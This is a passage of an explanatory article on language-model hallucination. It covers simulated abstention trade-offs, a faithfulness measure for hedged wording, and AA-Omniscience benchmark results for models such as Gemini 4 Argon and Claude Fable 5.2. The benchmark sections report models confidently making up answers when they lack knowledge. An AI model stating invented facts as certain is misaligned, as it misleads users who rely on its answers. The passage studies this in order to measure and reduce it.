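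The researchers illustrated the tax with the simulation mentioned earlier, of 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They gave each answer a random confidence score. Right answers tended to score higher than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlapped. They adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining difficulty came from the overlap. They then raised the confidence needed to answer until only 5% of all questions got a wrong answer.

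This table converts the results to 1,000 questions:

| | Right answers lost | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | none | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| AUROC 0.71 | 52% | 360 | 50 | 590 |
| AUROC 0.85 | about 28% | 540 | 50 | 410 |
| AUROC 0.95 or above | under 5% | over 712 | 50 | under 238 |

At an AUROC of 0.71, the model abstains on more than half the questions, and 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. To lower that share to 5% with the same confidence distributions, it would have to withhold about 97% of its correct answers.

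Two models with the same AUROC could have different losses, because the losses also depend on the shape of the distributions. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve of errors against right answers. The published AUROCs they reviewed were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, but these include figures for older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and a later model could do better.

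### Wording that matches the model's uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose letting a model give uncertain answers as long as it expresses the uncertainty. If a model has 100 answers that are each 60% likely to be right, abstaining on all of them would lose about 60 right answers. Hedging each one, as in "I think it was 1962, but I'm not certain", keeps the right answers and warns the reader that any of the 100 could be wrong.

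To measure whether the wording is honest, they compare two numbers for each claim. The model's internal confidence is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. Its decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone, which another language model estimates. Then

faithfulness = 1 − average difference between decisiveness and internal confidence

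Suppose six of ten answers give 1962 as the year a university opened and the other four give different years, so the internal confidence is 0.6. If "It opened in 1962" reads as 95% certain, the difference is 0.35 and the faithfulness is 0.65. A sentence that reads as 60% certain would have a faithfulness of 1.

A model that is usually confident could get a high average by always sounding sure, so the researchers average the scores separately at each level of confidence. On that measure, 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence, and current leading models mostly score between 0.5 and 0.7.

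This goal should be easier to reach than complete accuracy, because the model only has to match its wording to its own tendencies. The main weakness of this approach is that a model that gives the same wrong year ten times out of ten would be perfectly faithful if it stated that year with complete confidence. Yona and colleagues accept this as what they call an honest mistake.

Another objection is that people may prefer a decisive answer and would find constant warnings tiresome. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can mark only the doubtful detail in a long response, such as a date. The reader still has to check it, however. For a drug dose or a legal citation, declining to answer may be more useful than giving a guess clearly marked as uncertain.

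Training is difficult too, because examples of doubtful wording become outdated as a model learns, just as "I don't know" labels do. The model might also learn to sound unsure whenever it sees a rare name, even if it knows the fact.

Some researchers think better probes could still find a usable signal of truth inside the network. The hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found supports this view. Yona and colleagues think the search is worthwhile but doubt that one signal will work for every rare fact.

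### AA-Omniscience before and after its revision

AA-Omniscience, which counts wrong answers and abstentions separately, shows how commercial models have changed. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. It had a hallucination rate of 48%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 48% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly but guessed far more often.

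Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13, compared with 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. But *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best in class* reported that the model's hallucination rate was 88%. It led because it answered more questions correctly, which fits the argument of Yona and colleagues.

In September 2026, two new models guessed much less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that accuracy had not suffered. Google's Gemini 4 Argon then reached 15%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). These are results on the original test, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other figures:

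| | Effort | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | high | 54% | 88% | 40% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | maximum | 63% | 51% | 19% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 42 |

The 54% for Gemini 3 Pro is calculated from its other two scores, and Artificial Analysis later listed the model at 56%. The same list gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%, so Argon's share of right answers was about five points lower than its predecessor's. Argon and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same net score, although Astra gave many more right answers and many more wrong ones.

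In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out earlier ones that had become too easy. Most models score lower without the easy questions, so results from the two versions aren't comparable. On the new version, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had a rate of about 57%.

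Fable's rate follows from its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67, both the highest on the test. It must have answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which is 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. A user asking these questions would usually get a correct answer, but when Fable lacked the answer, it would make one up more often than not.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns something. A model that gives 10 wrong answers and abstains on 40 questions has a rate of 20%. If it learns the answers to 20 of those 40 questions, its rate rises to 33%, even though it makes no new errors. A low rate is also poor evidence that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, had the lowest rate on version 1.1 after the two Gemini models, at 8%.

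Developers now have more reason to care about the rate. Artificial Analysis bases 10% of its overall ranking on accuracy on this test and another 5% on avoiding hallucination, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Kalai and colleagues had asked for a similar change, a penalty for errors in the main rankings.

### Has Gemini 4 escaped the trade-off?

A model can reach a hallucination rate of 4% by abstaining often, so that rate doesn't refute the claim that fewer hallucinations mean fewer right answers. Testing the claim requires knowing how many right answers Gemini 4 lost by abstaining.

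The best clue is Argon's result on the original test, where it got 50% right and 7.5% wrong. Suppose it had been made to answer every question. The table shows what its caution would have cost, depending on how many it would then have got right:

| Right if it answered everything | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 7% | 84% |
| 60% | 17% | 81% |
| 65% | 23% | 79% |
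| 70% | 29% | 75% |

In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, avoiding 80% of wrong answers also meant losing about 28% of the right ones at an AUROC of 0.85, and under 5% at 0.95. If Argon knew no more than Gemini 3 Pro, its discrimination was close to the 0.95 case, which would be far better than most published results. If it could have got 65 or 70% right, its performance was near the top of the range already reported. GPT-6 Astra's 63% shows that a leading model at the time could know about that much.

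On version 1.1, Fable 5.2 holds the top three net scores, between 64 and 67. Argon and Carbon have a hallucination rate of 4% but are not among the top three, so they must have got no more than about two thirds of the questions right. Fable therefore gave at least 12 more right answers and at least 8 more wrong ones per 100 questions than either of them.

Argon's drop from 15% to 4% between versions is puzzling, because removing easy questions mainly removes right answers, which don't count toward the hallucination rate. The harder mix of questions may have made Argon more cautious, or the model or the grading may have changed. Google was still rolling Argon out to selected users when Artificial Analysis first tested it.

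The article on that first test does not explain what Google changed to make Argon guess less. Google may have improved the model's ability to detect gaps in its knowledge, or only rewarded it for abstaining. Either change could have produced the low hallucination rate, so the rate alone doesn't show which one Google made.

Several measurements could show whether Argon has improved in more than caution. Researchers could ask it the same questions twice, first allowing it to abstain and then requiring an answer, and count how many it answered correctly after first declining. They could also record its confidence in every answer and plot errors against right answers at each confidence threshold. If Argon gave more right answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same error rate, something other than caution must have improved. To tell whether that was knowledge or awareness of its limits, Google would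 need to compare versions of one model trained with and without a reward for abstaining.

### Knowing when to search

Yona and colleagues argue that a model needs to be aware of its own gaps even if it can look everything up on the web, because it has to decide when to search and what to believe.

Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without searching, and a search produces the right answer 90% of the time. If it searches for every answer, it gets 90 right. If its confidence scores identify the 40 questions it would get wrong and it searches only for those, it gets 96 right with fewer than half the searches. If it picks 40 questions to search at random, it gets only 72 right. A model whose confidence is always 60% can't choose better than at random, even if it is well calibrated.

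Real searches also return incomplete or misleading pages, as HalluHard's results with web search showed. In tests by Wei and colleagues, giving Llama retrieved documents before special training raised its right answers from 32% to 38%, but also raised its wrong answers from 53% to 54% because it abstained less. Training with the three-way reward taught Llama to abstain when the documents didn't help enough, and with documents it then got 44% right and 19% wrong.

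A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a programming question about "MCP". A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence", when the user means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software.

Finally, the model has to weigh what it finds against what it remembers. If it is sure that Birendra was the tenth king of Nepal and a web page names someone else, it has reason to look for a second source. If it was only guessing, it should give the page more weight. A model that can't tell whether it is sure or guessing may reject a correct page in favour of its own guess, or give up a correct memory because of a page that is wrong.
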